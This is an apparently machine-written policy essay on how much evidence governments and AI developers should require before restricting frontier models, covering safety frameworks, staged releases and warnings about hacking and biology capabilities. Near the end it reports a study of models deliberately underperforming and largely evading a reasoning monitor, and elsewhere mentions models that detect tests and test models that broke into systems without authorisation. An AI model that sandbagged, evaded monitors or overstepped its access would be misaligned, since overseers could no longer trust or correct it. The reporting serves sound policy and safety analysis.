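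A deliberate test is the closest thing to a pilot for a dangerous capability. Examples include AISI's simulated networks, Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox and a laboratory trial with volunteers. None of these tests required a criminal to act first, but someone had to decide to pay for each one.

A government that insists on evidence from real attacks will get it too late. In the example, $d$ is close to zero while the model is restricted, and $1-q$ is zero once anyone can download it, so $d(1-q)$ stays far below 56%. The exception is evidence from a similar but weaker model that is already public, which can be informative but will tend to understate what the stronger model could do.

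Time can also be useful without producing any evidence, if people spend it making the capability less dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies this for the risk that humans lose control of AI, which is a different problem from containment. In his scenario, which takes its numbers from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the final model would be about 57 times more dangerous than a regulator's limit allows. Safety research has to halve the danger 5.8 times to close that gap, which takes about 17 months at 2.9 months per halving if a company devotes all its computing power to the research. The regulator also promises that development will take no more than 30 months, to stay ahead of a rival. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it turned out to be less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the danger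 limit and the deadline.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) finds that the longest delays make sense when safety research moves at an intermediate speed. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, a long wait achieves little. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, many of whom might die of disease or old age during a delay, and this makes him more willing to accept risk. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the resulting case for haste abhorrent. But one can reject Bostrom's choice to count only people alive today and still accept his point about safety research.

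For hacking, the counterpart of safety research is finding flaws, writing patches and getting people to install them. Open-source maintainers have been patching so slowly that most of a six-month delay would be wasted unless someone also paid for more people to do the work.

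## How much evidence should governments and developers require?

Governments should require little evidence before making companies test their models and report the results, and much more before stopping companies from building or releasing models. Most people in the debate accept roughly this, but they disagree about what to do when a model might be dangerous, a restriction would be expensive, and good evidence probably won't arrive before the capability spreads.

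### The evidence dilemma

AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting evidence dilemma, in which a government can go wrong by acting early or by waiting. Their survey makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't say which mistake is worse. The 2025 edition warned that after a sudden leap in capabilities, a government that had waited might find it impossible to reduce the risk. Once a model's weights have been published, reducing the risk is close to impossible.

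Time alone won't remove all the causes of the dilemma. Researchers can't reliably explain why a model gives a particular answer, and its test scores don't reliably predict how it will behave in use. In one experiment, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, yet scored about the same as other models on standard tests. Legislatures also take years to pass a major law, and by then what it measures may no longer matter. Several laws, for example, apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but developers have since learned to improve a model by giving it more computing power when it runs.

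Other causes concern who holds the information. Developers often keep private what went wrong in training and how their models did on internal tests. Outsiders can't repeat the work, because the cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A government can't speed up the science much, but it can make companies disclose what they already know.

### Evidence-based policy and its critics

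In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic misuse. He said that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and asked three scholars to lead a study of what the state should do instead. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published the following June, defends evidence-based policy but counts many things as evidence, including simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries. It notes that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm.

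One argument for requiring evidence is that experts disagree so much. Some think large-scale AI-enabled attacks are decades away, and others think they could happen within months. A legislature that acts on one group's intuition may give up large benefits in medicine or science for nothing. The study therefore recommends focusing on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with a search engine or other existing technology.

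Marginal risk is a sensible test for a single release, but it works badly for a series of releases if each developer compares its model with the last one published. If every new open-weight model makes a hacker 10% more effective than the previous one did, no single release looks important, but after ten releases the hacker is 2.6 times as effective.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of the information a government would want, and they have reasons not to share it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of its cause. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down dangers, since the documents could be used against the firms in court. A government that looks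 only at the public record will therefore see fewer problems than there are.

Casper and colleagues also think that some calls for evidence are a way to stall. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades saying that the science was too uncertain to act on. The California study uses the same two industries as warnings, but without accusing AI companies of similar motives. Casper and colleagues are more critical of *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Bommasani and sixteen others. They say that five of the seventeen had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. A conflict of interest doesn't make an argument wrong, and the group has since disclosed such ties.

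### Rules on process and rules on substance

Casper and colleagues propose treating substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, differently from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule will produce the missing evidence.

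The paper lists fifteen measures of this kind. Developers would register their most capable models with the government even if they never meant to release them, pay outsiders to assess the risks, and report serious incidents. Courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would give each company a reason to keep up with the most careful one. By February 2025, the EU had adopted nine of the fifteen in full and five in part. Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government institute that studies AI.

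One objection is that the rules would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies had already promised to take the most demanding measures on the list, and that a company wrongly covered by a rule would only have to do some unnecessary paperwork. Another objection is that the information will lead to heavier regulation later. They answer that this would happen only if people found the information persuasive, which is how evidence should influence policy.

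The two camps are closer than they appear. The 2024 article set a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy. The California study recommends public disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protections and incident reporting, all of which are on Casper's list.

Containment is harder because it mostly needs substantive rules. A process rule might reveal that an open-weight model is about to match the best closed one at hacking, but it wouldn't stop the developer from publishing the weights. Disclosure can also help the capability spread. Casper and colleagues partly address this risk: they would give the authorities the full documents and the public a redacted version.

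### Innovate first, or prove safety first

People who favour "permissionless innovation" want governments to enforce existing laws, encourage voluntary standards and otherwise leave AI developers alone. Hacking and fraud are already crimes whatever tool the criminal uses. Regulators will tend to refuse too often, because they are blamed when something they approved does harm, but hardly anyone notices when a refusal delays a medicine or security tool. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour resilience over nonproliferation, also argue that there is no past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from AI as capable as people. Without data, one could justify almost any restriction by imagining a bad enough outcome.

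Two events in 2026 give permissionless innovation some support. Hugging Face's staff needed an open-weight model to analyse a break-in because the closed ones refused. The June order against Fable 5 took a tool away from defenders because of an attack that weaker models could also write. The investor David Sacks has accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) answers that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. The bigger weakness of permissionless innovation is that it relies on correcting mistakes after they happen, and nobody can recall published weights.

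Precaution puts the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to show that a system is safe before releasing it or even building it. This is roughly how governments treat new medicines. Drug companies run expensive trials because they can't sell the drug otherwise, so the rule produces the evidence. The developer also gets most of the profit from a release while strangers bear much of the risk, which is a fair reason to make the developer prove the system is safe. Small risks also add up. If each release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, then after 70 releases it is slightly more likely than not that one has happened. If the catastrophe is bad enough that society can't recover and try again, the average benefit of a release is irrelevant.

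No developer could currently meet a strict version of this standard, because nobody can put an upper bound on what a model can do. In practice, it would be a ban until the science improved. Some people want that. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. But Lifland is mainly concerned about losing control of superintelligent AI, and the argument for a pause is weaker if the danger is one more hacking model that a competitor will publish anyway.

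### Conditional commitments

A conditional commitment is a promise to take a stated action if stated evidence appears. It lets people who disagree about the future agree on a policy. Suppose a government promises that if a model passes a certain hacking test, it will impose a restriction costing $10 billion. For a sceptic who thinks the model has a 5% chance of passing, the expected cost is $500 million. For someone who puts the chance at 80%, it is $8 billion, but the restriction takes effect only if the model turns out to have the ability they were worried about. Both also have to say in advance what would change their minds, which is harder to do honestly once money depends on the answer.

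Developers have made many such promises. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks typically name a level of capability and the safeguards it would trigger. Google set a "critical capability level" for hacking at the point where a model would cut the cost of a major cyberattack to about a tenth. It also set a lower alert threshold, which Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed in 2025. The lower threshold matters because safeguards take time to build and need to be ready before a model becomes dangerous.

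There is still little evidence on how well these frameworks work. The company usually writes the test, runs it and decides whether the model passed. A model that detects a test may score below its actual ability. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that cross a danger threshold. One advantage of a cap is that it doesn't require agreement on how to interpret safety tests.

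Some promises are also too vague to check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This promise specifies an action but not the evidence that would trigger it, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the condition had been met.

A conditional commitment also binds only the party that makes it. If Anthropic promises to withhold a model with a certain ability and Moonshot doesn't, the promise delays the spread of that ability by about as long as Moonshot needs to catch up.

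### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock want governments to build the ability to regulate well but mostly not use it yet, an approach they call "radical optionality". In a shorter defence of the idea, Bullock (2026) argues that security and innovation conflict less than people suppose. Reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and reforms that help governments hire AI experts make a country safer without slowing anyone down much. Britain's AI Security Institute has ten times the funding of its American counterpart, though Britain has a far smaller economy and AI industry. Bullock also thinks companies might come to welcome competent regulators, because the alternative, if the public suddenly demands action after a disaster, is likely to be a clumsy law written in a hurry.

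Bullock accepts that the proposal won't fully satisfy either side. People who are confident that AI is dangerous will find it too weak, though still better than the status quo. Libertarians will doubt the government's promise not to use its new power against imagined dangers. The June order shows that the libertarians' worry is reasonable, although a department with more expertise might have used its power more carefully.

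One reader replied to Bullock that the harder problem is deciding when to use the powers. Radical optionality doesn't solve that problem, but a government could combine it with conditional commitments, so that its experts know beforehand which findings should make them act. For hacking, they would need to agree on those findings soon, because open-weight models have been only about four to seven months behind the frontier.

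### What a clean record proves

People often argue that AI companies have released many models without a catastrophe, so the next release is probably safe too. Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much such a record shows. If each release has the same chance $p$ of causing a disaster, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in $n$ releases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a record that clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

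$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly $-3$, and it is good when $n$ is large.

| Harmless releases | 3/n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

Thirty harmless releases are therefore compatible with a risk of up to about 10% per release. This is an upper limit rather than an estimate, because the record would look the same if the true risk were one in a million. But if a release is worth $1 billion and the disaster would cost $100 billion, the release is worthwhile only if the risk is below 1%. Showing that from the record alone would take about 300 harmless releases.

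Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew safely nine times before it broke up in 1986. Nine safe flights put an upper bound of 28% on the risk of losing a shuttle on each flight, and the fleet's 24 safe flights lower that bound to 12%. NASA's managers had put the risk at around 1 in 100,000, which would have taken about 300,000 safe flights to demonstrate. Some of the engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. They also had better evidence than the number of safe flights, because they had found damaged seals in boosters recovered from earlier launches.

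This calculation suits AI releases less well than shuttle flights because the releases aren't comparable trials. The newest model is more capable than its predecessors, which is the reason to worry about it. GPT-2's harmless record is almost no evidence about the safety of a model that can take over a corporate network. If only the last three releases were capable enough to cause a disaster, then $n$ is 3, and the upper bound is 63%.

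Releases also differ in who gets the model and for how long. Offering a model through a closed service with filters is a much milder trial than publishing its weights, and the trial of a published model doesn't end. Somebody could misuse GLM-5.3 in 2028, so counting it as harmless in 2026 is premature. The trials also aren't independent, because later releases become more dangerous as attackers learn from earlier models, and safer as defenders patch their systems. A release that is no more capable than models already public may hardly count as a trial.

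These problems could make a clean record either overstate or understate the safety of the next release. Test results and near misses, the AI equivalent of what the shuttle engineers had, are usually better evidence. Casper's process rules would make companies disclose both.

### Do expert forecasts keep up?

If the record of past harm is so uninformative, a government has to rely more on prediction. But experts have mostly predicted slower progress in AI capabilities than occurred. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The public and "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and someone would have done well by assuming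 that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen.

Some forecasts have greatly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054. It seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had already reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He says many of his forecasts assumed a pace between an older, slower trend and a faster one that began in 2024, and the faster one continued.

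That suggests the misses had a common cause, so they are weaker evidence of a general failing than the same number of independent misses would be. Forecasts over a shorter period have also done better. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. The FrontierMath forecast was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The one large error was on Cybench, which tests hacking skill, the area where errors matter most for containment. Forecasters were 20 percentage points too low.

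Todd mainly scored forecasts of what AI can do, and forecasts of its effects on the world have a different record. Most forecasters expected no large change in employment or economic output by now, and they were right. The people who predicted disaster if criminals got a model like Mythos Preview look too pessimistic so far. A government might reasonably conclude that dangerous capabilities will arrive earlier than most experts say, while staying unsure how much harm will follow. It should then be wary of waiting for experts to agree on dates. A conditional commitment does not require such agreement, because it takes effect when the capability appears.

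### What authorities did in 2025 and 2026

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury for taking a wait-and-see approach to AI in finance. The committee said this exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It recommended, among other measures, that regulators run stress tests that simulate an AI-related market shock. These tests would produce some of the evidence the regulators were waiting for without restricting anyone.

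The EU passed its AI Act in 2024. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, mainly because the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. The postponement didn't cover the duties on makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Those duties had applied since August 2025 and matter more for containment.

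The US government both loosened and tightened its oversight of AI. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, and that December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. But in June 2026 his administration shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 almost overnight. By the autumn, the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It had also backed an accord recommending measures similar to Amodei's proposal for "embedded evaluators", who are outside experts working inside a company with roughly an employee's access.

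The states mostly passed process rules. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and bars them from retaliating against whistleblowers. New York passed a similar law. These laws are close to what both Casper and the California study had asked for, but they don't create a licensing system for new models.

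Amodei wants Congress to go further. The federal law he outlines would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block a release or even a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees that the government should have that power but doubts that any procedure could let officials avoid contested judgment calls, given the state of the science.

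### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training the next generation, and needed the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He says no incident had prompted the delay, and there was no credible concern that one had occurred. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

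Anthropic's action in November was unusual because the company acted on its own judgment that its defences weren't good enough, which is a much lower standard of evidence than waiting for something to go wrong. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in the summer, but only after its test models had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes an earlier pause at Anthropic, which also followed incidents. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

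Lifland's group estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can presumably start in January with better methods and make up most of the lost time. The group expects a longer postponement from a rule that companies wait before using each new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept this wait throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, the full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes for federal law, would delay it by about two months.

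A six-week delay does little to slow AI down, since it sets progress back by only two or three days. For containment, it matters more whether the weights will be harder to steal. Six weeks of security work before the weights exist could help with that, even if the capability arrives on almost the same date, but nobody has published an estimate of how much. The delay won't give defenders more warning of what open-weight models can do, because it doesn't slow other developers and might let them catch up a little.

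Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit working on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The November delay was still ad hoc, and outsiders can't easily verify it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished the first stage of training on other models and would have turned to the later stages anyway. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would probably provoke a whistleblower. The embedded evaluators Anthropic has begun working with could settle whether the delay was real, if the company lets them publish what they find.

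## How have developers and governments described uncertain dangers?

Developers usually describe an uncertain danger by saying that they can't rule it out. Government bodies tend to report what they tested and decline to predict. Neither gives the public an estimate of how likely the danger is, and news reports have often made more definite claims.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, but published only a small version of it. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications", saying that people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected that other researchers could reproduce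 the model, and hoped mainly to limit who did so at first.

Wired's headline called GPT-2 too dangerous to publish, though OpenAI's announcement never did. An essay in Zeus News complained that nearly every news site soon ran some version of the story. It also says that the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) found that academics who worked on language were largely negative. Many thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human might also spread fake news, so perhaps people should stop making babies (The Next Web reproduces the post).

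People who worked on AI policy mostly approved, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They wanted the field to start developing rules for publishing risky research, even if this model wasn't especially risky. In defending the practice this way, though, they conceded much of what the critics said about the warning.

In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger and larger versions of GPT-2 and watching how people used each. It released versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, selected partners studied the larger ones. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model five times as large. One independent researcher planned to publish his own copy in defiance of OpenAI but changed his mind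 after talking to the company. The delay lasted partly because several other people chose to go along with it.

When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no cases of them doing so. It admitted that it couldn't know about every threat. This was a serious limitation, because nobody can monitor what people do with downloaded weights. OpenAI's partners had shown that misuse was possible. One partner fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. In another study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked the best GPT-2 samples.

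OpenAI was more willing to publish the largest version because readers rated its text only slightly more credible than the previous version's (6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72). Comparing each version only with the one before it can make every release in a series look harmless.

The harms OpenAI listed for GPT-2 arrived with later models. Bengio and colleagues find that criminals' use of AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, though there is little systematic data on how common it is. OpenAI correctly predicted the kind of misuse but was probably wrong about which model would be good enough for it.

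### Safeguards without a finding of danger

By 2025 developers had a more formal way to act on a danger they hadn't established. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra filters and tighter security for its weights. The company's policy requires these safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this but "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards. The company reserved the right to remove them if further tests were reassuring.

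Anthropic says its policy applies the stronger safeguards unless the company has shown that a model is far enough below the threshold. The company had some evidence of danger from its trials, in which novices using Opus 4 did significantly better at planning a biological weapon than novices using Google or earlier models. But in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying, "We’re not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

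OpenAI made a similar statement in July about ChatGPT agent, a product that can carry out tasks on a computer. It said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was treating it as "High" capability as a precaution. *Risky Business*, a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, praised this as an example for other developers. OpenAI then used almost the same sentence for GPT-5.

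More than a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still treated a new model "precautionarily" as High in biology. (A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model.) The wording is nearly the same as before, so it doesn't show whether the danger had grown, but the scores in the card are more informative. OpenAI compares the model with human experts on four tests of laboratory knowledge. Because the model often refuses such questions, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success, a method meant to err on the side of overstating the danger. On one test, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the 80% threshold. Astra passed three of the four thresholds, one of them only because of this adjustment.

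### Astra in August 2026

OpenAI applied the same approach to hacking on 7 August 2026, while it was still developing Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" capability. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

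OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. It promised to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model. On 3 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical and released it the same day, with more safeguards. By then OpenAI had much stronger evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks on browser flaws. On a fresh set of 20 flaws, it also found and used two that nobody had reported.

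Within four weeks, the assessment had changed from "cannot rule out" to "yes", which is unusual. Anthropic's later account of the Opus 4 decision still describes it as a precaution, taken because the company "could no longer confidently rule out" the danger. Testing whether a model can attack a browser is much easier than testing whether it can help a novice make a weapon, because nobody can ethically run the weapon experiment to the end.

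### How such a statement differs from a probability

Suppose a model is dangerous with probability $p$, and safeguards costing $c$ would prevent harm $H$ if it is. A developer that weighs costs against expected harm should apply the safeguards whenever

$$p > \frac{c}{H}.$$

If the safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm, a probability of harm above 0.1% is enough to justify them. The developer can truthfully say that it couldn't rule out the danger whether it puts the probability at 0.2% or 90%. The cost of the safeguards is better evidence of the developer's estimate than that statement. If they cost $1 billion instead, the same developer would apply them only if it thought the probability was above 10%.

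The statement also depends on how good the tests are. If 20 novices try a task with a model's help and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, by the same calculation as for a run of harmless releases. A developer that tests carelessly can rule out very little, even for a fairly harmless model. This may be partly why the phrase has become so common. Anthropic notes that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold, and companies don't usually want to delay a launch to finish the assessment.

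A developer could publish its estimate of $p$ next to the decision, and forecasters could later check how accurate such estimates were. The developer might worry that lawyers and journalists would quote a figure like 5% for years, and that the figure would look more precise than the evidence behind it. Those are real drawbacks, but without any number, readers are likely to guess one from the developer's tone.

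### What the press made of it

News reports on ChatGPT agent left out some of OpenAI's uncertainty. Fortune's headline said the product had the ability to aid "dangerous bioweapon development", though the article itself, Nolan's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (2025), reported that OpenAI had no definitive evidence. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) used "might" in its first sentence and quoted the words about helping a novice, but left out OpenAI's statement that it lacked definitive evidence for them. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* went furthest, reporting that testing had "revealed" the model could help non-experts do harm.

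Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "the risk is very real" and also that OpenAI couldn't say for sure whether the model would enable a novice to cause harm. Both statements can be true, since a risk is real whenever its probability is high enough to matter, but they are hard to report together because a headline has room for only one.

Coverage of Astra was more accurate. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted "cannot rule out" in its opening sentence and put the company's action in the headline. Reporting that a company has slowed a release may be easier than explaining what the company doesn't know.

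### System cards and official reports

Official documents differ widely in how they express confidence. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives margins of error for some results. For instance, the 4.7-fold increase in non-experts' odds of writing a feasible virus protocol has a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. That interval covers only chance variation in one experiment, not the likelihood of an attack, and AISI warns that its report "should not be read as a forecast". Bengio and colleagues, writing for governments, say it is plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. This range covers nearly every possibility, so it doesn't help a minister decide which to plan for. The 2026 edition of their report added forecasts and scenarios from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to make the possibilities more specific.

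OpenAI, AISI and Bengio's group all admit that tests can miss things, and OpenAI has published some of the most worrying evidence about its own tests. The Astra card describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do. In one experiment it reports, OpenAI told models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor reading the models' written reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". A low score on a dangerous task is therefore less reassuring than it used to be. AISI's report on models up to October 2025 found that some could underperform when told to, but that there was "not yet evidence" that any did so spontaneously.

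Still, a system card accompanies a product, and five of the seven points at the top of the Astra card describe improvements or added protection. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its section on alignment to say that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The correction was useful, but many people will have read only the first version.

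The Astra card's section on AISI's own tests is more cautious. AISI found that Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes without writing down any reasoning, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. But AISI had not tested whether Astra evades monitors, so it "makes no claims about the overall monitorability of the model". It added that it had little time and that the 31-minute figure might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

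The documents are less helpful on disagreement among experts. More than 100 experts contributed to the report by Bengio and colleagues, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to advise on it. According to a disclaimer, the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair, any individual writer or the governments behind it. That lets people with very different opinions work on one text, but readers can't tell how many of them expect dramatic acceleration and how many a plateau. A government deciding how long to wait for evidence might find those numbers more useful than wording everyone could accept.

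### Fear as marketing

Some of the same people have since faced the accusation that Anandkumar made in 2019. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark helped write the GPT-2 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied to a post by Clark, accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when a company gets the government to write rules in its favour, such as rules that start-ups can't afford to follow. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups.

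Competitors make the accusation too. After Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "clearly incredible marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes him comparing it to threatening to drop a bomb on people and then selling them a bomb shelter for $100 million. Less than four months later, OpenAI gave Axios the first story on Astra and announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in the model.

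Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei also rejected the charge, and Hoffman, a prominent technology investor, defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Some of the facts fit the capture theory poorly. California's SB 53 puts its main duties on large developers, including Anthropic, and not on most start-ups. The federal law that Amodei wants would let the government block Anthropic's own models, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department did take two of them away. Anthropic could still gain if the rules hurt its rivals more, but it would be taking a considerable risk.

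A company's warning is stronger evidence of danger if the company would lose money by giving it, because it then has less reason to give a warning it doesn't believe. OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2 in 2019, so it lost little by withholding the model and gained a lot of attention. The warning alone was therefore weak evidence of danger. Opus 4 was a commercial product from a company with over $2 billion in annualised revenue, and its new filters used extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate customers. With Astra, OpenAI paused some work and risked delaying the launch. But the launch came only 27 days after the warning, so OpenAI may have sacrificed little compared with the publicity it gained.

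Some warnings have also proved right. OpenAI confirmed its suspicion about GPT-6 Astra, and in AISI's later tests Astra models broke into a network that Mythos 5 had failed to breach. The April warnings about Mythos Preview have a mixed record so far, since similar abilities have spread but no disaster has followed.

A true warning can also be effective marketing. If a hacking model frightens a bank's security team, the bank will want to use it on its own systems before attackers do. A company's profit from a warning is a reason to want outside tests, but it doesn't establish whether the warning is false.

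### Reasons to play a danger down

Companies also have reasons to understate risk. Customers may leave if safeguards get in their way, regulators may step in, and a developer that slows down may lose its lead. A company gains by saying that its model is extremely powerful, but loses by saying that it can't control the model or keep the weights safe. Readers therefore probably have more reason to suspect exaggeration in statements about capability, and omission in statements about control and security.

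Competition can also weaken promises. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios reports that the company withdrew this commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. That may be correct, but every developer can use the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

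Employees have been blunter than their companies. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In his opening post, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). His posts had 169 million views within days.

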